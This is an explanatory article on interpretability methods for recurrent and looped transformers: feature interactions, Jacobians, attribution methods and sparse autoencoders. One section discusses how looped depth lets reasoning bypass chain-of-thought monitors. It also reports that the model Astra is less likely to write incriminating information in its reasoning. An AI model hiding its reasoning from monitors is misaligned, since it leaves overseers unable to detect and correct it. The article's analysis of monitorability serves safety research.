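# Explaining recurrent and looped neural networks through feature interactions across iterations

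## What is iterative computation, and why does explaining one iteration not explain the next?

Iterative computation applies one rule repeatedly to its own output. Most neural networks pass a signal once through a series of different layers, but some apply the same layers, with the same learned weights, over and over to an internal state. Recurrent neural networks are the older kind, and they dominated text and speech processing before transformers replaced them. Looped transformers are newer, and several language models with billions of parameters now use them.

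Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes, usually by finding which internal quantities drive which outputs. An iterative network applies the same rule repeatedly, using each output as the next input. Even with careful measurement, an explanation can be right about one application of the rule and wrong about what the network does four applications later. An effect that seems absent in one iteration can appear later through another part of the state, and the rule may respond differently once the state has changed.

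One iteration of such a network has the form

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

where h(t) is the *state*, the vector or set of vectors that the network carries from one iteration to the next, and x(t) is whatever input it has at iteration t. The function F is the *update map*. Training sets its weights, and after that F stays the same at every iteration.

Recurrent networks and looped transformers differ in whether the input x(t) changes between iterations. A recurrent network reading a sentence takes in a new word, or piece of a word, at every iteration, and its state has to hold whatever it will later need from the earlier words. A looped transformer receives all the text so far at the start and processes it several times, so the state at the fifth iteration is a reworked version of the state at the fourth. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, describes the contrast as reusing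 weights across time steps versus reusing them across the depth of the architecture. Predicting a recurrent network's later states therefore requires knowing the words still to come, while a looped transformer's later states follow from F, the constant input and the starting state.

A state may hold thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything alone, so researchers describe it in terms of *features*. A feature is a direction in the state, or a single unit, that stands for something identifiable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. One can measure how features affect each other by nudging one slightly and recording how much every feature changes after the next update. The table of all these responses is the *Jacobian* of F. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of feature i's next value with respect to feature j's present value. Each Jacobian describes the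 network's responses at one particular state, and the same nudge may have a quite different effect at another.

### Two features, four iterations

A network with only two features, a and b, is enough to show the trouble. Let it update them by

a′ = 0.9a + 0.5b
b′ = −0.5a + 0.9b

and start from a = 1, b = 0, with no further input. The Jacobian here is simply the four coefficients, and it is the same at every state, so there is nothing about a single iteration left to discover.

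After one iteration a is 0.9. All of that comes from a's own earlier value, since b was zero. The obvious reading is that a sustains itself and loses a tenth of its size each time, which would leave 0.9⁴, or 0.656, after four iterations. The left half of the table has the actual values. (The right half belongs to a variant of the network that comes up below.)

| Iteration | a | b | a with ReLU | b with ReLU |
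|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.900 | −0.500 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.560 | −0.900 | 0.810 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.054 | −1.090 | 0.729 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.496 | −1.008 | 0.656 | 0 |

By the fourth iteration a is about −0.50, so even the sign of the forecast is wrong. While a was passing 0.9 to itself, it was also lowering b to −0.5. At the second iteration b begins to lower a, and it does so more strongly at the third and fourth. This is *feedback*, influence that leaves a feature, passes through others and returns to it at a later iteration.

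We can account for the whole −0.496 by listing every route the initial 1 in a can take to reach a after four iterations. The signal is in either a or b at each of the three iterations in between, so there are eight routes.

- The route that never leaves a contributes 0.9⁴ = 0.656.
- Six routes make one trip into b and back. Each contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × (−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.2025, and together they come to −1.215.
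- The remaining route goes to b and back twice, and contributes 0.0625.

These add up to −0.496. The one-iteration reading was exactly right for the direct route but missed the other seven, which pass through b. Going from a through b and back to a takes at least two iterations, so measuring a's effect on itself over a single iteration cannot detect these routes.

A second network has the same weights but applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit) to both features, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The first iteration would have set b to −0.5, but the ReLU makes it 0, and the same happens at every later iteration. Because b stays at zero, none of the seven routes through it affects a. Feature a goes through 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 to 0.656, which matches the naive forecast. That forecast, based on the first iteration, fails in the network without the ReLU.

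A ReLU network acts as one fixed linear map (affine if it has constant terms) as long as the same units stay on and the rest stay off. The set of states that share an on/off pattern is a *linear region*, and the map changes when the state crosses into another region. In the two-feature network, when neither feature is negative, b stays on only while it is larger than five ninths of a. The Jacobian has the original four coefficients while b is on, but when b is off its row is all zeros, so b can't receive anything from a or pass anything back.

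The start at (1, 0) already lies in the region where b is off, and the state never leaves it. From a start at (0, 1), the ReLU has no effect for three iterations, and the state passes through (0.5, 0.9), (0.9, 0.56) and (1.09, 0.054). By then b is less than five ninths of a, so the next update switches b off, and from then on a shrinks by a tenth each iteration. At the seventh iteration a is 0.735, whereas without ReLUs it would have been −0.487. Someone who had fitted the first three iterations perfectly, including the feedback, would still have got the seventh wrong.

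An explanation of one iteration may not extend to the next, both because influence comes back through other features and because the map itself changes with the state. Both problems occur in large models. Transformers seldom have the toy network's sharp borders, though, because attention uses softmax, a smooth function. Their Jacobian therefore tends to change gradually from one state to the next, whereas in a pure ReLU network it would change abruptly.

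### Three things an explanation might be for

People can want quite different kinds of explanation for an iterating network, and they easily take evidence for one kind as evidence for another.

Someone may want to explain the output at one state, such as why a came out as 0.9. It did because a was 1 before, its weight on itself is 0.9, and b was zero. The coefficients explain this output completely.

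Explaining a trajectory requires more. The list of eight routes explains why a equaled −0.496 after four iterations, but we have to trace the influence through every iteration and, in the ReLU version, also know which units were on at each one. In practice, that usually means running the network and keeping a record. The resulting explanation covers the recorded run but may explain little about a run from another starting point, as the start at (0, 1) shows.

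Predicting an iteration without running it requires a property of F that still holds in states the network has not reached. Without ReLUs, each update turns the state by about 29 degrees and lengthens it by about 3 per cent, so we can calculate that a becomes positive again at the tenth iteration, when it is about 0.47. With ReLUs, this rule fails once b switches off. Prediction then requires knowing where the border between b being on and off lies and whether the state will cross it. It is far from obvious that a trained model with thousands of dimensions has any comparably short rule.

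### The parts of a looped transformer

An ordinary transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, or blocks. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a small network, the MLP, processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the vectors into probabilities for the next token.

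A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) describe the general layout in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. The opening layers (the "prelude") run once and prepare the text. The model then applies a stack of layers, the repeated block, several times. The state is the set of vectors, one for each token, passed from one iteration to the next, and F is one pass through the whole repeated block. The closing layers (the "coda") run once on the final state and produce the output. Blayney and colleagues call each execution of a layer a *virtual layer*, so two layers looped eight times give sixteen virtual layers.

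Many of these models also use *input injection*, where the repeated block receives the opening layers' representation of the text at every iteration. The model joins this vector to the current state vector, and a learned matrix compresses the pair back to the length of one vector. The loop in these models usually starts from random numbers, so all the information the state holds about the text comes from the injection.

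For some of these models the update can be written in a form close to the two-feature example. Blayney and colleagues take it over from earlier work by Prairie and colleagues:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R

Here x is the state, e is the prepared input, the matrix A governs how much of the old state carries over, and B governs how the input enters. R stands for everything nonlinear, including attention and the MLP. The toy network had only the A term. In a looped transformer without injection, A is the identity matrix, so the old state carries over whole and the block can only add to it. With injection, the model learns A, which can let old content fade while the input keeps coming in. This affects whether the loop settles at a *fixed point*, a state that the update leaves unchanged. The equation does not fit every model, since some rescale the state inside the loop. It also leaves R unspecified,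 and most of the interesting interaction between features happens there.

A layer can produce different output on the second pass even though its weights are the same. When a transformer generates text, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token, which attention uses when processing later tokens. The developers of the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B tried to save memory by having both passes share one store. Raschka reports that this made the model worse, and the released version keeps a separate store for each pass. The second pass was evidently producing keys and values that were different from those of the first, and useful.

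### Looped models in 2026

The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied a single block repeatedly and learned when to stop at each position in the text. Three models with public weights show how much the designs have varied since then. Most of the figures come from Raschka, and the totals in the fourth column include every execution of a block.

| Model | Blocks with their own weights | Passes through the loop | Block executions | Input injection |
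|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (3.5 billion parameters) | 2 opening, 4 repeated, 2 closing | whoever runs it decides, e.g. 32 | 132 at 32 passes | yes |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48, all repeated | 4 | 192 | no |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22, all repeated | 2 | 44 | no |

Huginn is a research model whose developers varied the number of passes at random during training so that it would learn to work with different amounts of computation. It can stop early when two successive passes give nearly the same next-token probabilities. Ouro, from ByteDance, has a learned gate meant to choose which pass supplies the output, but the released code computes all four passes regardless. Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, always makes two passes. Its developers found that further passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

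The appeal of looping is mostly that the model stores fewer weights. A model that runs 22 layers twice does about as much arithmetic as one with 44 separate layers but stores half as many layer weights. Looping also seems to help with some kinds of task but not others. Raschka describes a 2025 paper, *Beyond Parameters*, in which extra loops left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged but improved results on multi-step mathematics.

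The best-known case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is also the least certain. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built the new model with "recurrent depth", another name for looping. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that only part of the architecture is looped, and that OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model, and promised more details of the architecture later.

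That statement is compatible with a few loops but, as Raschka observes, equally compatible with a conventional model that has up to twice as many layers. He still thinks looping is highly likely. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) noted at the time that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. On 5 December 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described the model as only "reportedly" looped. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the weights are not public.

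### Why hidden iterations matter to people who read a model's reasoning

Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can read this text, the *chain of thought*, for signs that a model is planning to do something it should not. The text is useful for this partly because an ordinary transformer has limited depth. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that, because information moves only upward through the layers while the model produces a token, any long chain of steps that each depend on the one before has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. In a looped model, each extra loop allows a longer chain of steps between one written token and the next, and those steps do not appear in the text.

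People disagree about whether this makes looping worse than other ways of deepening a model. Raschka argues that reusing layers does not suppress the visible chain of thought, but adds hidden computation before the next token, as additional ordinary layers would. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts this for models of equal depth. It argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once, and may be slightly easier, since shared weights restrict what the model can compute. The essay also notes that a looped transformer, unlike a classic recurrent network, passes no additional hidden state from token to token, so its unwritten reasoning cannot accumulate over a whole conversation.

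The more serious worry, which the essay takes from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that the number of loops may be easy to increase in a finished model. Adding layers to a finished transformer is not easy, but running a block sixteen times instead of four only requires changing a setting, and perhaps a little more training to make the extra passes useful. A developer could test a model with few loops and later, under commercial pressure, run it with more.

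No one knows yet how much hidden depth would be too much. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, once proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it performs no more than 100,000 serial operations without going through words. He put one pass through GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so his limit would allow some 250 loops. Geoffrey Irving thinks such a limit offers no protection, because specialists in circuit complexity have told him that bounding the depth of a computation constrains it only if the bound is very low. The essay also gives an estimate, which it describes as shaky, that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can manage tasks twice as long without writing anything down. Additional loops probably help less than additional layers, but no one has published the comparison for a model of Astra's size.

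OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there, but does not attribute the decline in monitorability to looping. Two months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reported that "some architectural changes" improve a model's reasoning without a written chain of thought, and that better prediction of text in the initial training does too. If that is right, part of the problem would remain even if every developer stopped using loops.

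Even an accurate chain of thought does not record the states between two tokens. Understanding what happened there requires reading the state itself and working out how F changed it. As in the example with a and b, a monitor that inspected the first pass could see a feature sustaining itself and have no warning that it was about to reverse. The problem is harder if an operator raises the number of loops after testing, because even a flawless account of the trajectories seen in the tests ends at the last iteration that was run. Anything known in advance about later iterations has to come from prediction.

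## How is the effect of one feature on another measured, within an iteration and across several?

Interpretability researchers use "feature interaction" for two different quantities. *Directed influence* is how much a change in one feature now changes another feature one or more iterations later. A *joint effect* is the difference between the effect of two features together and the sum of their separate effects. Either can exist without the other. A purely linear network, such as the two-feature example without ReLUs, has directed influence but no joint effects. A unit that multiplies a by b has a joint effect even when both are zero, although a small change in either one alone would not change the unit's output.

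### Directed influence over several iterations

Measuring directed influence takes two vectors per feature. The feature's *direction* d is what one adds to the state to increase the feature, and its *reading* r holds the weights that turn a state into the feature's current value. (For a feature that is a single unit, both simply pick out that unit.) Within one iteration, the influence of feature j on feature i is rᵢ · J dⱼ, where J is the Jacobian at the present state. Over k iterations, the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians at the successive states of the trajectory:

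influence of j on i after k iterations = rᵢ · J(k−1) ⋯ J(1) J(0) dⱼ

J(0) is the Jacobian at the starting state, J(1) the one at the next state, and so on. Writing out the product for three iterations shows where paths come in. In feature coordinates, its entry for i and j is

the sum, over all features m and p, of J(2)ᵢₘ J(1)ₘₚ J(0)ₚⱼ

Each term follows one path, in which feature j changes p, p changes m, and m changes i. With n features, there are n choices for each of the k−1 intermediate features, so n^(k−1) paths connect any pair. The two-feature network had 2³, or eight, paths over four iterations. With 16,384 features, an ordinary number for a language model, there are about 4.4 trillion paths over the same four iterations.

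Computing the total effect is still easy, because one can multiply dⱼ by the Jacobians one at a time without listing any paths. Identifying which paths mattered is harder. Keeping only the strong ones can mislead, since in the two-feature example six weak paths together outweighed the strong one.

The product describes only small changes along one trajectory, with one sequence of inputs. The list of paths is complete only if the features account for the whole state, because any part they miss can still carry influence from one iteration to the next, and that influence will not appear on any path.

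### Joint effects

The simplest way to measure a joint effect is to switch two features on and off and compare all four combinations:

joint effect = f(a,b) − f(a,0) − f(0,b) + f(0,0)

Here f is the outcome of interest, such as another feature's value some iterations later. The last term corrects for subtracting the starting level twice. If f = ReLU(a + b − 1), and each feature is 1 when on and 0 when off, the outcome is 1 with both features on and 0 in the other three cases. The joint effect is therefore 1, the entire outcome. The Jacobian does not reveal this interaction. With both features off, the unit is off too, so every derivative is zero and neither feature seems to matter. With both on, each derivative is 1, as it would be in a plain sum.

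*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) points out that the four-way comparison is a coarse version of a mixed second derivative. Dividing the comparison by the sizes of the two steps and letting the steps shrink gives ∂²f/∂a∂b. *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) interprets that derivative as how much one variable's meaning changes per unit of change in another. Its example is a yield sign, which means "stop" to an automated driver when a car is passing and "go" when the road is empty.

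The four-way comparison and the second derivative can give different results. In the ReLU example, the second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, and the four-way comparison is nonzero only because its steps cross the kink. If a and b go from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the comparison gives zero (3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0). A claim that a and b interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies their starting values and how much each changes.

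### How joint effects build up in a loop

For a smooth update map F, we can work out what a second iteration does to joint effects. A small change u in the starting state becomes DF u after one iteration and DF(DF u) after two, where DF is the Jacobian acting on a change. Now shift the starting state by another small change v and see how that response alters. The first iteration responds to u differently, by an amount D²F[u,v], and the second iteration carries this difference forward. The second iteration also begins from a state that has moved by DF v, so its own response to the incoming DF u is different too. Together:

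D²(F∘F)[u,v] = DF(D²F[u,v]) + D²F[DF u, DF v]

The inner derivatives are taken at the starting state, and the outer ones at the state one iteration later. The term DF(D²F[u,v]) is the joint effect of the two changes in the first iteration, carried forward through the second. The term D²F[DF u, DF v] is a new joint effect that arises when the two changes, each already transformed by the first iteration, interact in the second.

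Suppose a and b stay constant while a third feature follows c′ = 0.5c + ab. Starting from a = b = 1 and c = 0, c is 1 after one iteration and 1.5 after two. Of that 1.5, 0.5 is carried over from the first iteration and 1 is added by the product ab in the second. With more iterations, the joint effect of a and b on c approaches 2, even though the product appears only once in the update rule.

Testing every pair of features over a single iteration can miss interactions that appear only after more than one. Suppose a different update rule copies a into p and b into q, and sets c to the product of the previous values of p and q. After one iteration, a and b have had no joint effect on anything, so the test correctly finds no interaction between them. Their only joint effect appears after two iterations, when c contains ab.

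Over k iterations, the same reasoning gives k terms, one for each iteration at which the changes can interact. The Jacobians of the remaining iterations carry each term to the end. In a ReLU network, all these terms are zero as long as the state stays inside one linear region. Joint effects therefore come only from changes large enough to switch some unit on or off, so finding them requires the four-way comparison with changes of realistic size.

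### Methods that look only at the two ends

Most published methods treat the network as a single function from inputs to an output. *Integrated Hessians* builds on an older method, Integrated Gradients, which divides an output among the input features. One chooses a baseline input z that stands for "nothing there", moves in a straight line from z to the actual input x, and averages the slope of the output along the way:

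φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − zᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(z + α(x − z))/∂xᵢ dα

The shares φᵢ add up to f(x) − f(z). Each share is itself a function of the input, and Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, therefore apply the method again, to the share, to find how much of feature i's importance comes from feature j. For two different features this gives

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − zᵢ)(xⱼ − zⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(z + αβ(x − z))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

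All the Γ values, including each feature's value with itself, again add up to f(x) − f(z). Averaging along the line matters because outputs often flatten out at real inputs. Janizek and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes XOR, whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. The second derivatives are zero at all four input combinations, and Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions when both inputs are off as when both are on. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction when both are on.

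Interaction scores depend on the method, even for a simple product. For f = x₁x₂ with a zero baseline and both inputs at 1, the four-way comparison gives a joint effect of 1. Integrated Hessians gives ¼ each to Γ₁₂, Γ₂₁, Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂, so it attributes half the output to the features' own effects, though neither feature has any effect alone. Integrated Hessians also fails on unmodified ReLU networks, because their second derivatives are zero. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, without retraining. This seems harmless in a single pass, but in a loop every iteration would add a small error, so it would be wise to check that the smoothed network still follows the original trajectory.

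*Archipelago*, the method of Tsang and colleagues, needs no derivatives. Its detector makes the four-way comparison for every pair of input features, once with all other features at their actual values and once with all of them at the baseline, and averages the squared results. It uses only these two settings because trying every on/off combination of the other features would take exponentially many runs. The detector then merges overlapping pairs, so if "not" interacts with "very" and "very" with "bad", the three words form one group. A separate step scores each group by running the network with only that group present and subtracting the baseline output.

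Detecting an interaction should be kept separate from scoring it, because a pair's joint effect and its overall effect can have opposite signs. "Bad" and "awful" each lower a review's score, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their joint effect is positive although the pair is negative. Tsang and colleagues object that Integrated Hessians uses the joint effect as the pair's score. They compared only each method's most extreme scores on film-review phrases with human sentiment labels, and found correlations of 0.84 for Archipelago and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. This looks to me like a dispute about what to call a score, though, and it gives little evidence about which joint effects exist.

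Tsang and colleagues tested the detector on four synthetic functions with known interactions. It ranked the pairs perfectly on all four, while the other methods either did no better than chance on three of them or could not run. However, they designed those functions around the two settings that the detector inspects. The detector can miss larger interactions that need some features present and others absent.

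*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains the outputs of recurrent networks, and was applied to one that reads a bank customer's history event by event and scores the latest event for fraud. It lays the history out as a table, with a row for each feature and a column for each event, and replaces rows, columns or single cells with average values. It runs the network on many of these altered histories and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, which gives each row, column or cell its share of the score. The paper also considers two easier approaches, but freezing the state and varying only the latest event explains nothing about the past, and treating the whole state as one extra feature gives the past only a single score.

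Long histories would take too many runs, so the method first works backwards from the latest event until all the older events, grouped together, have a negligible share of the score. In the cases that the network flagged as fraud, about a tenth of the history was enough. The latest event accounted for only 41 per cent of the score on average, so an explanation of the current input alone would miss roughly 59 per cent. The customer's age also had a suspiciously large share, and a later audit confirmed that older customers had more false alarms.

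Integrated Hessians, Archipelago and TimeSHAP do not show what happens between the input and the output. One can apply Integrated Hessians or Archipelago to a loop by using features of the state at one iteration as inputs and a feature several iterations later as the output. This measures the total joint effect over those iterations, but it cannot distinguish an effect that formed at the first iteration and persisted from one that formed at the last. TimeSHAP does not isolate joint effects, because its weighted sum divides them among the events involved.

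### Splitting the state at every iteration

*Contextual decomposition* does follow the state through the loop. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed it for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which control their memory by multiplication. At each word an LSTM updates its memory c by

c(t) = keep(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + admit(t) ⊙ new(t)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The two gates, keep and admit, contain numbers between 0 and 1. To explain the role of one phrase, the method divides the state into β, which comes from the phrase alone, and γ, which is everything else. It then repeats three steps at every word:

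1. Each gate applies a squashing function to a sum of contributions from β, γ, the present word and a constant. The method gives each contribution a share of the result, averaged over all the orders in which one could add them.
2. Every gate is now a sum, and so is the memory it multiplies. Multiplying out gives a list of separate products.
3. Products that involve only the phrase go into the new β. Products that mix the phrase with other words go into γ.

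After the last word, β's contribution to the output is the phrase's score. The mixed products in step 3 are joint effects, formed when something remembered from the phrase combines with something else at a gate. Contextual decomposition calculates them at every iteration but then pools them in γ. To isolate the effect of a negation such as "not good", Murdoch and colleagues subtract the scores of the phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase, much as in the four-way comparison. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative, whereas four older methods rated "favorite" neutral or negative.

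The shares in step 1 are a convention, and *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions is a source of error. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters on a problem with a known answer. They trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers contained in a sequence, using 50 networks for each task. A correct explanation should give each number a score that rises as the number increases, or falls if the network subtracts it.

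Contextual decomposition tracks the state through every iteration, but its scores can still be wrong. They were almost perfect on addition. On subtraction, they should have had a correlation near 1 with the first number and near −1 with the second, but the average correlations were −0.26 and −0.50. Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on order, so the network has to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates were close to 0 or 1, where the method becomes inaccurate at dividing a squashing function's output into shares.

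A much simpler method, which multiplies each input by the output's slope, passed with correlations of 0.98 and −0.99. The slope comes from the same product of Jacobians as directed influence. But the ranking reversed on real film reviews, where Arras and colleagues deleted the words each method rated most important and measured the loss of accuracy. Contextual decomposition scored 92 and the slope method 66, on a scale where random deletion scores 0 and a brute-force search scores 100.

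| Method | What it measures | Does it follow the state between iterations? |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Jacobians | Directed influence of small changes | Yes, with one Jacobian per iteration |
| Integrated Hessians | Joint effects of pairs of inputs | No |
| Archipelago | Joint effects of pairs and groups of inputs | No |
| TimeSHAP | Share of each input feature, event or cell | No |
| Contextual decomposition | A phrase's contribution without its interactions | Yes, in LSTMs |

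### Where the features come from

The features in the networks above were words or columns of a table, but the state of a language model has no such ready-made parts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns features from examples of the state. Its encoder turns a state into a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state by adding up one direction per active feature. Each feature then has the reading and direction required by the formula for directed influence.

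An ordinary SAE learns which features are present, with no regard to how the model computes one from another. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP layer and one on its output, and add a penalty on the Jacobian between the two lists of features:

loss = error of the input SAE + error of the output SAE + (λ/k²) × the sum of |Jᵢⱼ|

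Here k is the number of features active at once, and λ sets how strongly training favours features with few links. A full Jacobian between two lists of 32,000 features would have about a billion entries for each token. With 32 features active on each side, only 1,024 entries can be nonzero, which makes the training computationally feasible.

At moderate λ, the SAEs rebuilt the model's states almost as well as ordinary SAEs, with far fewer strong links between features. Farnik and colleagues also tried models whose weights they had reset at random, and the links in those models stayed much denser. They needed this comparison because the penalty favours sparse links and would produce some sparsity in any model. They then tested whether a Jacobian also predicts the effects of larger changes by lowering one input feature by 1, when a typical value was 2.5. In 97.7 per cent of pairs, the output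 feature changed by about as much as the Jacobian predicted.

This is good evidence about directed influence but almost no evidence about joint effects, because the check changes one feature at a time. The product ab would pass perfectly even though the effect of a depends on b, because the product is linear in a for any fixed b. The method also covers only a single MLP layer, without attention. Extending it to a looped transformer would require a Jacobian for the entire repeated block and one shared list of features for its input and output, so that each iteration's output features are the next one's input features. Even then, the links would not stay sparse across iterations. If each feature affects five others per iteration, one feature can affect 625 after four iterations.

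### Features that persist, and features that move

Two studies from 2026 look at features over time. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ordinary transformers, so time here means position in the text and not passes through a loop. Their SAE gives every feature a memory with its own learned rate of decay:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

where aⱼ is the feature's activation at the present token, and λⱼ says how much of the old value to keep. For a small model, Pythia-160M, the typical λ was about 0.13, so most features fade almost at once. A few last much longer, and these slow features keep track of the subject of the text.

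This equation has no term through which one feature can affect another, but the features still behaved as groups. Luo and colleagues found sets of features that tended to be active within 16 tokens of each other, such as sets concerned with sports, clinical studies or family. They then followed a passage with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. The features that usually accompanied a given feature were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. Randomly chosen features with similar activity and persistence showed no such difference.

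Luo and colleagues tested whether features that are regularly active together influence each other. They used past features of an ordinary SAE to improve its reconstruction of later states, and let each past feature contribute along the directions of eight others. Using the eight features that were usually active with it helped only slightly more than using random features whose directions overlapped with its own to the same degree. Using the eight features with the most similar directions helped more than either. The most likely explanation is that the subject of the text activates the whole group, and that most of what remains of a feature in later states lies along its own direction. Features that are regularly active together may therefore have little directed influence on each other, although better reconstruction is only indirect evidence of causation.

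In recurrent networks a remembered item may not even keep its direction. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, presented at the ICLR conference, study networks whose state in the linear case is

h(t) = Wₓx(t) + Wₕh(t−1)

An input that arrived s iterations ago now lies along WₕˢWₓ, its original direction after s applications of the recurrent weights, so its direction changes with each iteration. When the network must store inputs from more iterations than its state has dimensions, these directions have to overlap, which Sharma and colleagues call *temporal superposition*.

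The main test asks a network with a two-dimensional state to repeat each input after a delay of k iterations. Overlap causes two kinds of error. An item of the wrong age may have a component along the direction the output reads, so it affects the answer too early or too late. Two remembered items may also add up to something that resembles a third, which never occurred. A ReLU on the output helps by setting negative outputs to zero. Networks can then store items that aren't due yet so that they contribute negatively to the output, which causes no errors as long as inputs are rare.

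When inputs are frequent, items stored this way are more likely to interfere with each other. Suppose a waiting item contributes −1 to the output, another item contributes 0.5, and negative totals become 0. Alone they produce 0 and 0.5, but together they produce 0, a joint effect of −0.5 between two unrelated memories. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is why their networks trained on frequent inputs did not store items this way. When they gave a network five kinds of input to remember, it kept some for the full delay and dropped others entirely. With long enough delays, only the most important kind remained. These were small networks trained on a recall task with independent inputs, so it is unclear how far the geometry carries over to language models.

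Measuring directed influence with one fixed list of features makes an item that merely ages look like a chain of different features, each causing the next. That interpretation would be misleading even though the Jacobians would be correct.

### Do the chosen features decide which interactions appear?

Measured interactions depend to a large extent on which features are used as coordinates. The product pq is purely a joint effect of p and q. But if p = a + b and q = a − b, the same quantity equals a² − b², on which a and b have no joint effect. The network's response to a specified change in the state stays the same under this change of coordinates. Once u and v are fixed, D²F[u,v] is therefore a property of the network, but it doesn't establish whether u and v should be called features.

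In language models, too, whether an interaction appears can depend on the choice of SAE. *PolySAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose decoder can also use products of two or three features. One product combines a "coffee" feature with a "star" feature in contexts about Starbucks. The strength of these products does not simply reflect how often the features occur together. An ordinary SAE might instead have a separate Starbucks feature, leaving no interaction between "coffee" and "star" to find.

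Some choices of features nevertheless give measurably simpler descriptions than others. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) switches random subsets of SAE features on and off and measures how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is left unexplained by the sum of the features' separate effects. In 18 combinations of model and behaviour, SAE features left less unexplained than rotated versions of the same directions. If the choice of features were arbitrary, the rotated versions should have done equally well. Joint effects remained, and including pairs of features improved the ranking of unseen feature combinations in all 18 cases.

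SAE features also leave out part of the state. Luo and colleagues report that ordinary SAEs with about 20 active features per token captured about 73 per cent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's state. In a looped model, the part they miss would also enter the next iteration, where it could change the features that the SAE does describe. Comparing the state predicted from the features with the actual state a few iterations later would show how much this matters.

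## When does a linear approximation around one point predict later iterations?

The product of Jacobians shows how small changes spread along a trajectory, but every iteration has its own Jacobian, so we have to run the network to compute the product. If one Jacobian J served for every iteration, a small change u would become Jᵏu after k iterations, and we could calculate the effect after a thousand iterations as easily as after four. In a nonlinear network, this can work only while the state stays in a region where the Jacobian hardly varies. The obvious place to look is near a fixed point, where the state barely changes from one iteration to the next.

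### Finding fixed points and slow points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, made this into a general method for trained recurrent networks. Keep the input constant, often at zero, and define

q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|²

The function q is half the squared distance that the state h moves in one iteration, so it is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. (The original version is for continuous time and uses the state's rate of change.) An optimiser starts from a state the network visited during normal operation and adjusts it, keeping the weights fixed, until q stops falling. It has to do this from many starting states because q usually has many minima.

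Minimising q finds both *attractors*, the states towards which nearby states move, and *saddle points*, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along a few. Running the network until it settles would be simpler, but it would find only attractors, because the state moves away from a saddle point along the repelling directions.

Saddles mattered in a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs, where each output had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input. Searching from 600 starting states, Sussillo and Barak found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three signs, and 16 of the other 18 were saddles with a single repelling direction. As they gradually strengthened a pulse that should flip one sign, the network's state came closer to a saddle before it crossed to the attractor for the new combination.

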